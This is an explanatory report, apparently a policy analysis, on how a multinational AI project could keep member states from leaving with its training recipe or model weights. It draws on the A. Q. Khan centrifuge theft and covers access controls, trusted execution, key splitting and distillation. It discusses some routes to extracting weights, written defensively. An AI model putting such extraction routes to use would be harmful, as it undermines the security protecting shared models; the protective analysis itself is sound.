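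Late in 1974 the Dutch partner asked Khan to translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the more advanced G-2, into Dutch. He spent sixteen days with them unsupervised. According to a secret government report of July 1979, quoted in the Dutch broadcaster VPRO's account of the affair, *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), FDO also needed some of its manufacturing reports in English. Khan offered to have his wife translate them and took them home. The investigators concluded that he had been in a position to collect everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

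Khan should not have had this access. *Part 1* (2021), the first post in a series on Khan based on archive documents, summarizes a British government file on the affair. The file is inconsistent about his clearance, but it records that the three countries had to approve any outsider who worked on the project, and that a Dutch security officer lost his job for not telling their joint commission about Khan. It also notes that officials had wrongly treated a security clearance as proof that someone could safely see technology useful for making weapons.

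A colleague did become suspicious of Khan. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) reviews the case of Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO whom Khan asked in 1975 to come to his house and photograph centrifuge drawings. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously to report a foreign colleague, then called again because he saw no sign of action. That October FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work, and in December he left for Pakistan with copied drawings and details of nearly a hundred suppliers. In 1977 Khan was still writing to Veerman to ask for photographs of secret items.

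Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left. Laufer traces its first centrifuge to the German G-1, while Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, thinks it was largely Dutch. They agree that the faster model that followed was based on the G-2, whose documents Khan had translated. He also had money, autonomy and European suppliers, so the documents alone do not explain how quickly he succeeded.

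Translation was an integration point, although Urenco's partners do not seem to have treated it as one. The German and Dutch designs came from different national programmes, and the partners could not combine their work until someone had translated one side's papers. Khan had to read every page closely to translate it, and he had the training to understand what he read. In two or three weeks he saw more of the German machine than most Dutch engineers would have needed to see for their own jobs.

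The equivalent jobs in an AI project may look just as unimportant. Someone will write the summary for member governments, merge code from different teams, or take notes when the leads decide what to try next. AI can now do much of the translating, which removes one such job if the project controls who reads the output.

Vetting in 1972 might not have stopped Khan. *Part 1* found no sign in the British file that he took the job to steal anything. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. He received the German papers a few months later. In a joint project, a change of government could alter the position of all of a member's staff on the same day, including those working at integration points.

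### Which arrangement suits AI

GE could keep the technology in its engine core secret from Snecma because the core was already a separate part. The same core design could be used in a bomber and an airliner, and Snecma needed to know its dimensions, loads and power output, but not how GE made the turbine blades. A centrifuge's technology is even easier to keep secret from its operator, who puts in uranium gas and takes out two streams of it.

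The central parts of an AI project are harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model that practises repairing broken programs but never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. The reinforcement learning team therefore needs a pretrained model that can already repair a few programs, which depends on how much computer code the data team included. When training stalls, the teams have to work out together whether to change the data, the model or the tasks. If they exchanged only specifications, such as "we need a model that solves one task in twenty", each failed attempt might require another large training run.

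National modules are therefore a poor choice for data mixture, architecture, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Mixed teams suit this work better, with a limit on how many compartments each member's staff may enter. The limit would also slow research, but less than confining each subject to one country would, because most teams would still have people from three or four members, and the rest could carry on if one member left.

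Other work has simpler interfaces, which makes it easier to divide by nation. The host state could run data-centre operations as a national module, since it would keep most of that knowledge anyway. If software controls are good enough, members could serve a sealed model whose weights they cannot read, an arrangement similar to the one at Urenco's plants. A member could also build training environments by itself. It might simulate a hospital's records system, write a grader for it and hand over the finished package without learning how the project trains on it. If the member left, it would keep what it had built, but that would be only a small part of the recipe.

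Even with modules and a limit on compartments, the project needs a few people who see how the central parts fit together. If it needs six such people and they come from six countries, six member countries could leave with an overview of the recipe, even if each obeys the limit everywhere else. Choosing all six people from two countries would reduce that number to two. An overview is less than full know-how, but a departing member would know from it which experiments to repeat.

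The CFM56 partners solved this by letting GE integrate the engine. An AI project could do the equivalent by filling the six posts from the one or two members that could already do the most damage by leaving, probably the host state and the largest contributor of chips. The other members would have to accept a lesser role, which America's partners in the F-35 fighter programme resented.

International bodies often rotate sensitive posts among their members instead. For example, the chair of the committee that supervises ETC passes to a different government every year. This does little harm because the committee doesn't design the company's machines. But if eight members took turns directing an AI project's training runs, each would eventually have a citizen who had seen how the whole recipe fits together.

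## Training models without seeing the full recipe or the weights

Members of a mixed team need to test ideas together, but they do not all need to see every part of a test. A joint project could keep its code, data and weights on a controlled cluster, where software combines a researcher's change with parts of the recipe the researcher cannot see. Some commercial services already let outsiders train models in roughly this way, and chip makers sell hardware meant to hide a model from the people who run the machines.

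### One experiment in a controlled cluster

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher tests whether partial credit helps a model learn to repair broken programs faster. The project's grader gives one point only when a repaired program passes all its tests. The researcher writes forty lines of code that give a fraction of a point for each test passed, and tries them on a small public model. For the real run on the cluster, the researcher can select "the current base model" and "the standard settings" but cannot open either.

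| Step | What the researcher sees | What the researcher can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting the change | Their own code, a description of its inputs, and results on the public model | What kinds of task the real system handles |
| Approval | Yes, or no with a reason | What the project considers sensitive |
| Merging with the sealed parts | A job number or a short error message | Sizes and limits, if the message is too detailed |
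| Training | The time elapsed and the share of tasks solved so far | The model's rough size, from its speed and the number of chips |
| Results | The score with and without the change, and a margin of error | Whether partial credit works |

The experiment's result is the most valuable thing the researcher learns, and withholding it would make the experiment pointless. If the researcher's government left the project the next day, it would have a method that works and a rough idea of the model's size, but not the weights, the data or the exact settings.

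A score might rise because the model learned to pass the easy tests and ignore the actual bug, and the researcher would notice this only by reading some of the model's repairs. The project could return twenty of them after somebody checks that they contain no sealed material.

One score reveals little about the sealed parts, but many scores together reveal more. Someone who tries two hundred data mixtures and gets a score for each will learn roughly which proportions work best, without seeing the project's own mixture. The project would therefore have to track all the measurements that a member's researchers have collectively received, as well as the compartments they have entered.

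### What commercial training services reveal

The best-known working example is Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025. According to the company's *Tinker* overview, customers write the training loop, including the data and the rule for scoring the model's answers, and run it on an ordinary computer, while the company runs the chips. Customers train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how the model behaves while the model's own weights stay fixed.

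Customers mainly use four commands: one computes how the adapter should change, one makes the change, one generates text from the model and one saves the current state. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *API Reference*, customers can get the model's name, the size of the adapter, the program that splits text into units, and a measure of the model's error on their data. They can also get the probability that the model gave to each piece of text, which they need to write their own scoring rule. The reference also lists gradients, the calculated directions in which to adjust the numbers in training. A joint project would probably keep gradients inside the cluster because they depend on the sealed weights.

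Most models on Tinker have public weights, and customers can normally download what they have trained. Baseten's service has very similar commands and also allows downloads. But Tinker briefly hosted a large model with closed weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that customers could immediately train and use a model with 594 billion parameters, but that its weights would stay closed until outside safety testing was complete, which the company expected to take about a week. Until then, customers could not download even their own trained versions.

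Thinking Machines Lab works in stages because of the risk of misuse. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists monitored access and hosted training among the steps that can come before a public release. Inkling 2 Small shows that outsiders can usefully train a large model without holding its weights, but it provides little evidence of how well this arrangement would withstand a state that had years to prepare.

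Tinker also divides secrets differently than a joint project would need to. The company keeps the model, and customers keep their data and training loop. If a member's researchers worked this way, they would still have the complete code for the later stages of training on their own computers when their government left, so a joint project would need to run those loops on its own servers. It would also have to protect pretraining. Tinker's customers never see that stage because it is finished before they start, but the joint project's data, architecture and pretraining teams would still be working on it together.

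### Access lists, second approvals and limits on outgoing data

Access lists are the simplest control. *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that Tinker's business customers can already divide their organization into projects, open each project's data and training runs only to its members, and retrieve a log of what people did. Such a list takes little effort to run, apart from the time people spend waiting for access. But somebody has to administer it, and an administrator who can add anyone to any list can also add themselves.

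The project could require two signatures before anyone changes an access list, runs new code next to sealed data or takes a file out of the cluster. The signatures should come from different members, because two colleagues who expect to leave the project together may approve each other's requests. Checking submitted code is especially important, since a program that can read the training data could also copy it into the results.

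If researchers submit 300 changes a day for approval and each takes ten minutes to check, the project needs 50 hours of reviewing a day, or more than six full-time reviewers. AI could do much of the checking, but people would still have to decide the doubtful cases. Reviewers also learn what other people are trying. A reviewer who approved changes from every team would soon have one of the best overviews in the project, so each should cover only one or two compartments.

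Limiting outgoing data works well for protecting weights because they are large. If the cluster can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying a trillion-weight model of two terabytes would take about five and a half years. People could still use the model, since one gigabyte is enough for half a million answers a day of 2,000 characters each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a limit of this kind for a data centre that rival states would both trust, along with on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world.

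The limit hinders the project when it has to move weights, for example to a data centre in another country, and every exception needs its own safeguards. It also doesn't protect the recipe, much of which is short enough to write on a page or memorize.

### Hiding a model from the people who run the machine

Access lists and network limits depend on the operator of the computers. A trusted execution environment is meant to protect data even from the operator. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys the operator never has, and on recent AI chips the protection also covers the connections between chips. The operator can switch the machine off but should not be able to read the model or alter the program.

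The members also use remote attestation to check that the right program is running. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Members in other countries compare this fingerprint with that of the version they have all inspected, and send the decryption key for the weights only if the two match. Changing even one line of the program would change the fingerprint, so a host state that did this would not receive the key.

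Encryption barely slows the arithmetic. The slowdown comes from moving data, because chips have to encrypt whatever they send to each other and decrypt whatever they receive. The most recent detailed measurements are by Asad and Grunseid (2026) of the company Confidential.ai, who compared the same machine with protection on and off in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) tested an older chip, the H100. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found far larger slowdowns for training.

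| Study | What the chips were doing | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests on B200 chips with well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests on one B200 with standard software | 35–39% |
| Chrapek and Copik | Answering requests on the H100 | 4–8%, less for larger workloads |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13%, or 24% with lower-precision arithmetic |
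| Lee and colleagues | Training on four chips | 8.7 times as long on average |

The two training results differ so much partly because NVIDIA had not yet released its software for protecting several chips together when Lee and colleagues did their study, so they wrote their own encryption routines to imitate it. Their training software also sent data in many small packets and had to encrypt each one. For the largest model they tested, sending fewer, larger packets cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times. The newer figures are a better guide to current hardware, but the older ones show how severely protection slows training when the software is not designed for it.

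For a training run that costs $480 million in computing, an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent would be $48 million to $62 million. The real figure for a frontier run could be higher, and nobody can yet estimate it from Asad and Grunseid's results, because they used only one machine with eight chips and a frontier run needs thousands of machines. With protection on, network cards cannot read a chip's memory directly, so data going to another machine takes a slower route through the main processors. A new hardware standard should eventually remove this detour, but the machine they tested did not support it.

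Protection also makes faults harder to find. NVIDIA disables the tools that show engineers what a protected chip is doing moment by moment, because those tools could leak the contents of protected memory. The project's cluster engineers could still tune their software on unprotected machines with a non-sensitive model, but some faults appear only in the full-sized run.

### Splitting a key

If one official held the key to the weights, that official's government could unlock them alone. Key splitting prevents this by dividing the key into shares that several people must combine. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in an equation.

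Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project picks a random number, here 5, and writes the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. It works modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The first member's share is f(1) = 12. The second member's share is 0, the remainder of f(2) = 17, and the third's is 5, the remainder of f(3) = 22. The project then deletes the equation.

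Two points determine a line, so any two members can work out the key. From the first share to the second, the value goes from 12 to 0, so the slope is −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from the first share gives the key, 12 − 5 = 7. The other pairs get the same answer. But a member who knows only that f(1) = 12 learns nothing about the key, because each of the seventeen possible keys fits exactly one line through that point. The key could be 0 with a slope of 12, or 1 with a slope of 11, and so on. The same method works for real keys, which are far too long to guess.

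Under the two-thirds rule in the Forethought plan, six of the nine founders would have to combine their shares. The project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder gets one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to recover the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. Any four founders can block decryption by refusing to take part.

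Giving every founder an equal share of the key does not quite match the plan's voting rules. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and releasing a model's weights would need two-thirds, so no release could pass without American consent. But with equal shares, the other eight founders could unlock the weights without the United States. If the drafters wanted the United States to keep its veto, they could encrypt the weights a second time with a key that only the United States held.

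A departing member's share keeps working until the project issues new shares. In the example with three members, suppose the third state leaves with its share of 5. Either remaining member could still recover the key with the departed state's help. The two remaining members can prevent this by choosing a new line through the same key, such as f(x) = 7 + 9x, which gives them new shares of 16 and 8. Anyone who combines the old 5 with the new 16 gets 13 instead of the key, 7.

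They also have to destroy their old shares, because any two of those still give the key. Encrypting the weights again with a new key would also be safer, although this does not protect an old encrypted copy the departing member may have kept. With eight founders left, a two-thirds rule still requires six. If four of the nine left together before anyone issued new shares, the remaining five could not open their own stored weights.

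Key splitting protects weights in storage, in backups and in transit between data centres, but not in use, because chips cannot run the model while it is encrypted. Once six founders have approved, the machine's memory holds a readable copy, and anyone who can extract it no longer needs their consent. A project would therefore need to combine split keys with trusted execution, so that the key goes only to a machine that has passed the attestation check.

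### Training without a complete copy of the weights

Another approach is never to put the whole model in one place. Large models consist of layers, and engineers often split these into consecutive blocks on different machines, with each machine passing its results to the next. Eight members could each hold one block and train the model together. But a participant that moved from block to block over several months could collect all of them.

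*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that makes such a collection useless by constantly changing the blocks. Suppose one block passes the number 10 to the next. On Monday the project adjusts the first block to multiply its result by 3 and the second to divide what it receives by 3, so the second block still ends up with 10. On Tuesday the project adds a factor of 5 in the same way, so the blocks now multiply and divide by 15. If someone connects Monday's first block to Tuesday's second, the first sends 30 and the second divides it by 15, giving 2 instead of 10. The real scheme uses large grids of random numbers instead of single factors, and participants discard each grid as soon as they have applied it.

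In tests on two small language models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on their predictions. Changing the blocks every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3 per cent and used about 10 per cent more memory. During training, the changes increased the time by 1.6 per cent and memory use by less than 1 per cent. Long and colleagues then connected mismatched blocks and tried to repair the model with further training. The mismatched model initially performed no better than a random one, and repairing it took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

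That is a strong deterrent for the volunteers and small companies the scheme is designed for, but a weaker one for a government. Sixty per cent of $480 million is $288 million, which many states could afford, and the departing member would still save the other 40 per cent. Nobody knows whether the 60 per cent figure holds for frontier models. The largest models tested had only around a billion parameters, and all the tests simulated the participants on a single machine.

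The scheme hides only the weights. Its designers say that the code, data and settings can be public, so it would not stop a member from taking the recipe. They also warn that it prevents safety evaluations that require access to the model's internals. A joint project would probably not want to train a frontier model that its own safety team could not examine. It could let a small team assemble the complete model inside a trusted execution environment, but that team would be an integration point.

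### The host state

A state that hosts the machines is the hardest member to protect against, because after leaving it can keep everyone else out and examine the machines for as long as it likes.

Trusted execution mainly helps against an operator who has taken over the software or is listening in on the connections between chips. Asad and Grunseid measured its speed and took its security for granted, as did Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the inside of the chip package is safe, and they exclude attacks that deduce secrets from side effects such as timing. A departing host state with a national laboratory might be able to attack the chip in both of these ways.

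*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks trusted execution and related methods fourth in importance for AI security. It ranks eighth a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which engineers still have to design and build. More than twenty specialists from industry, government and research advised on the paper.

Attestation raises a further problem if the host is the United States. The signatures in Asad and Grunseid's system trace back to Intel and NVIDIA, two American companies, so the other founders would be relying on them to expose wrongdoing by the US government. Other hosts have less influence over the manufacturers, but their partners would still need to trust the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it as difficult for rival states to come to trust existing chips.

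*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure for the chip, with an extra processor that enforces rules on how people may use it. Several states could set those rules jointly, and the weights could be encrypted so that only particular chips could read them. The design would have to be open to inspection and withstand tampering even by governments. If it worked, it could also stop a departing host from using the project's chips to train its own models, which ordinary encryption does not prevent.

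With existing hardware, the project could at least make its approval temporary. The protected program could erase its key every 24 hours unless six founders renewed their consent. If the host state left, the others would stop renewing, and the host would have until the next deadline to break into a running machine. After that, it would have only encrypted files. But the model would also stop for everyone whenever a network failure or a political quarrel delayed the signatures.

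Spreading a model over many participants protects it poorly if one of them hosts much of the computing. Long and colleagues assume that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. If a project divides a model into eight blocks and places eight copies of each at random, a participant with 1 per cent of the machines has about a one-in-a-billion chance of holding every block at the same time. A host with half the machines, which is the American share in the Forethought plan, has a 97 per cent chance.

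The project could avoid this by always keeping at least one block outside the host state. The machines would then have to exchange data across a border at every training step, and the overheads measured on a single machine do not include that delay. The host would still keep its own blocks and the hardware.

### Learning from the model's answers

None of the protections for weights stops a member from training another model on the answers it receives. Long and colleagues summarize research from outside joint projects in which one group copied machine translation systems by training on their output, and another recovered part of a commercial language model with a limited number of queries.

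Members of a joint project would collect many answers from its models in their normal work. If 10,000 officials in one country each asked for 50 answers a day, their government would have 125 million after 250 working days. Those answers would be valuable training data, particularly if the officials had marked which were good.

The project can make imitation less efficient by returning only text, without the probabilities that Tinker gives its customers. Those probabilities reveal more about the model because they show how likely it was to produce each piece of text. The project could also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, limit how many answers each member receives, and look for questions that seem designed to cover every subject in turn. But strict limits would annoy ordinary users, and researchers would sometimes need the probabilities.

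When a member leaves, the project can close that member's accounts but cannot recover the answers already saved on government computers. The departing member could keep training with those answers, but it would get none from models the project finished later.

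## How quickly frontier AI know-how loses its value

A joint project keeps improving its methods after a member leaves, so what the member took becomes less useful over time for competing with it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model by a factor of g each year, a former member still using the methods it left with will need gᵗ times as much computing as the project after t years.

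If, for illustration, the computing needed to reach a given result falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a former member's recipe would need 1.7 times as much computing as the project's newest one after six months, 3 times as much after one year and 9 times as much after two. If the project's newest training run cost $480 million in computing, a former member would need to spend $1.44 billion to match it with a one-year-old recipe and $4.3 billion with a two-year-old recipe.

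The old recipe still produces the same model, at a falling price. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so repeating the $480 million run would cost about $284 million two years later. A government that only wanted a model good enough to find flaws in its neighbours' software would lose nothing by waiting. The ageing of know-how therefore protects the project's lead but does little to keep a former member from building a model with a particular dangerous capability.

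### How fast training methods improve

The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of published language models. They estimated that the computing needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. At a steady yearly rate, that is a factor of about 2.5 a year, somewhat less than the rounded 3 that people usually quote.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where this gain came from. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the tested improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects. After adding improvements found in other research, they could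 account for a gain of less than 100 times in small models.

Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew as Gundlach and colleagues used more computing power. They could explain a 3,360-fold gain by extending this trend to the scale of 2023's models. Most of that gain came from the transformer, and part came from a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

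In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and settings cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they cut it by a factor of roughly 44.

| Estimate | Total gain | Gain per year | How far behind a recipe is after two years |
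|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000 times, 2012–2023 | 2.5 | 6.2 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | 3,360 times, same period | 2.1 | 4.4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Under 100 times, same period | 1.5 at most | 2.3 times at most |
| Patel and Han, small models | About 44 times, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 3.5 times |

The last two columns assume steady progress. For pretraining, they suggest a g of 2 to 2.5 fits the record better than 3. A former member with a small cluster would fall behind more slowly than one with a large cluster, but it would also have gained less from the recipe.

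All these estimates rely on published methods, and secret ones may improve at a different rate. They also provide little information about reinforcement learning and the other later stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids the second problem by using test scores to find later models that match an earlier leading model with less computing power, or score higher with about the same amount. This method requires knowing how much computing power each model used, which the leading companies often don't disclose.

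### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, data that leading laboratories rarely release (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

OpenAI tested each model on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The model had to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 60 per cent would score 0.51.

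Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year afterwards.

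It would be wrong to put 7.1 into the ageing formula, because loss also falls when a developer trains a bigger model or uses more data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same results plotted against the computing power used in training, which OpenAI's chart leaves out. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The commenter offers this as the default explanation and doesn't claim to know that it is true.

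The measurements may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison, and that the test set was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

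Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Two broad capability indices also don't show the break of early 2026. To explain the mismatch, METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use long answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

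The most useful lesson for a joint project may be that progress has been uneven. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. A researcher who left with GPT-4's pretraining recipe could have trained a model with nearly as low a loss almost three years later, though perhaps at a higher cost, since developers can use better methods to make a model cheaper instead of better. But that researcher would have known nothing about training models to reason, which produced most of the progress in those years. After February 2026, the same pretraining recipe would have fallen behind quickly. Knowledge in different compartments can therefore lose value at very different speeds, and knowledge that has lost little value for two years may suddenly become obsolete.

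If gw is right about the two years of accumulated research, some of OpenAI's methods were valuable secrets long before any released model used them. A project that counted a secret's age from the day of discovery would open such methods too early.

### When anyone can download an equally good model

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long many secrets stay useful. Once an open-weight model matches the one the project had when a member left, the former member gains little from being able to train the project's model.

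Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using its own capability index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) got a similar result from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete.

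The lag is longer for some skills, including cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

| Measurement | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 6 months |
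| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |

In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at three months for certain capabilities and more than six months for open models in general, so the range has not changed much in a year.

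These figures probably understate how long a secret lasts. *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies may also reach a score privately months before they release anything. As an illustration, doubling the four-month average and adding three months of private use gives eleven months. On that basis, a departing member's knowledge of how to reach the project's current level would be worth guarding for about a year.

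The limit applies less to knowledge of how to build the next model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. A state that downloads one gets a finished model without the training recipe, whereas a former member that has the recipe can keep improving it. Still, each release means that someone outside the leading companies has found methods that reach that level, so the project's secret methods are no longer the only ones that do.

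The lag could also grow. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for restrictions once open models become dangerous enough. The US government has already debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. If governments did stop open releases, a departing member's secrets would keep their value for longer. The same would be true if the project were well ahead of every company, because outsiders would take more time to catch up.

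### Independent discovery

Outsiders can also find a method for themselves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. If either company had been relying on secrecy to keep its lead, the secret would have lost almost all its value by that evening. The companies may not have found their proofs on the same day, since one could already have had a result and rushed to release it after the other published.

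This kind of coincidence is unusually likely in mathematics. Everyone knew exactly what to prove, and checking each attempt took little compute. In AI research, there is no published list of undiscovered training methods, and testing a candidate can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, with a result that may not hold for a larger model. In Epoch AI's experiment, agents failed to match a human training method they had not seen, even though they had a clear score to improve.

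On the other hand, the leading companies read the same papers, recruit from one another and run into the same bottlenecks. Work on data is probably closest to the mathematical case. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many past improvements in data by training models on different selections and comparing the results. An outsider with enough chips could therefore rediscover a secret filter for web pages fairly soon. A fix for a fault that appears only in the largest training runs would take longer to rediscover, because few outsiders can afford runs of that size.

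### What lasts longer

Estimates of g don't capture that kind of fix, so it is easy to undervalue. Patel and Han explain that much research on model design has aimed to make larger runs possible at all. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and the connections between chips can become too slow. Knowing how to prevent these problems doesn't make a small model much cheaper to train, but a state without that knowledge could own 100,000 chips and be unable to use them together. The knowledge is likely to stay useful until the project changes its hardware, and some will last longer.

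Records of failed experiments may also lose value slowly. An idea that failed because of a basic flaw will still fail in five years. But some ideas fail only because the models at the time were too small or the data too poor, and a former member that trusted an old record might miss a method that had since started to work.

A few ideas also last for many years, far longer than the average rate of improvement would imply. The transformer dates from 2017 and is still in use. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold improvement to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, far more than to any other change they studied. A laboratory that had kept such an idea secret would have had good reason to protect it well beyond the usual year.

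The departing member's researchers will also keep improving their recipe. If the project improves its recipe by a factor of g each year and they improve theirs by a factor of h, the gap after t years is (g/h)ᵗ. With g = 3 and h = 2, they would be 2.25 times behind after two years, compared with 9 times if they made no improvements. If they improve their recipe as fast as the project does, the gap never grows. The skill in improving recipes that they learned in the project may therefore be worth more than the recipe they remember.

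AI could make secrets lose their value sooner but make short leads much more important. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. If g, the yearly improvement factor, rose to 10, a six-month-old recipe would be 3.2 times behind, compared with 1.7 times at g = 3. A member that left just before such a burst, with a model able to do useful research, might also be able to start its own.

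Know-how would lose its value more slowly if laboratories agreed to slow down. Pachocki has proposed that they adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and not go past them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. While a project waited at such a limit, a former member's recipe would stay close to the frontier. If the former member ignored the limit, it could use the pause to catch up.

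### Expiry dates and an early cut-off

Because most secrets lose their value, a project can give each compartment an expiry date. The ageing formula gives a starting point. If the project decides that a secret no longer matters once it is k times behind, the time this takes is

t = ln k / ln g

For k = 4, the period is two years if g = 2, about fifteen months if g = 3, and about seven months if g = 10. The project can shorten it if open-weight models or published papers are likely to catch up before it ends.

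Each piece of work should have its own opening date, rather than one date for the whole compartment. If a pretraining compartment opened completely every January, it would reveal settings chosen the week before. With a rolling period of twelve months, each setting would stay closed until it was a year old. Opened work would be shown to other project staff but not published.

The periods below are judgements based on the evidence above.

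| Know-how | Closed for | Reason to change the date |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixtures and filters | 12 months after last use | Somebody publishes a comparable method |
| Pretraining settings | 12 months after last use | The project stays on the same design for longer |
| Training environments and graders | 6–12 months | New models solve nearly all the tasks |
| Major ideas in model design | 24 months, then a review | Outsiders find or publish the idea |
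| Cluster software and fault records | Until the project retires those chips | The same faults appear on the new chips |
| Failed experiments | A review every year | The reason for the failure no longer applies |
| Weights | No fixed date | An open-weight model matches them, including in dangerous skills |

Anyone who wants to keep material restricted past its expiry date should have to explain what a rival could still do with it, much as American officials do for Sigma 18. Otherwise people will extend every date out of caution. Expiry dates also make the access limits easier to run. A member limited to four compartments could see old work from the other six, and when a researcher changed teams, their old job would stop counting against the limit once all its secrets had expired.

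The formula also suggests that the project should stop showing a member's staff new work as soon as the member announces that it will leave. If the treaty requires a year's notice, the staff's most recent knowledge of the recipe will be a year old when they leave, and 2 to 3 times behind at the usual estimates of g. They could spend the year handing over their duties, documenting older systems or working on material that has expired. The cut-off would have to cover meetings, experimental results and the newest models as well as files.

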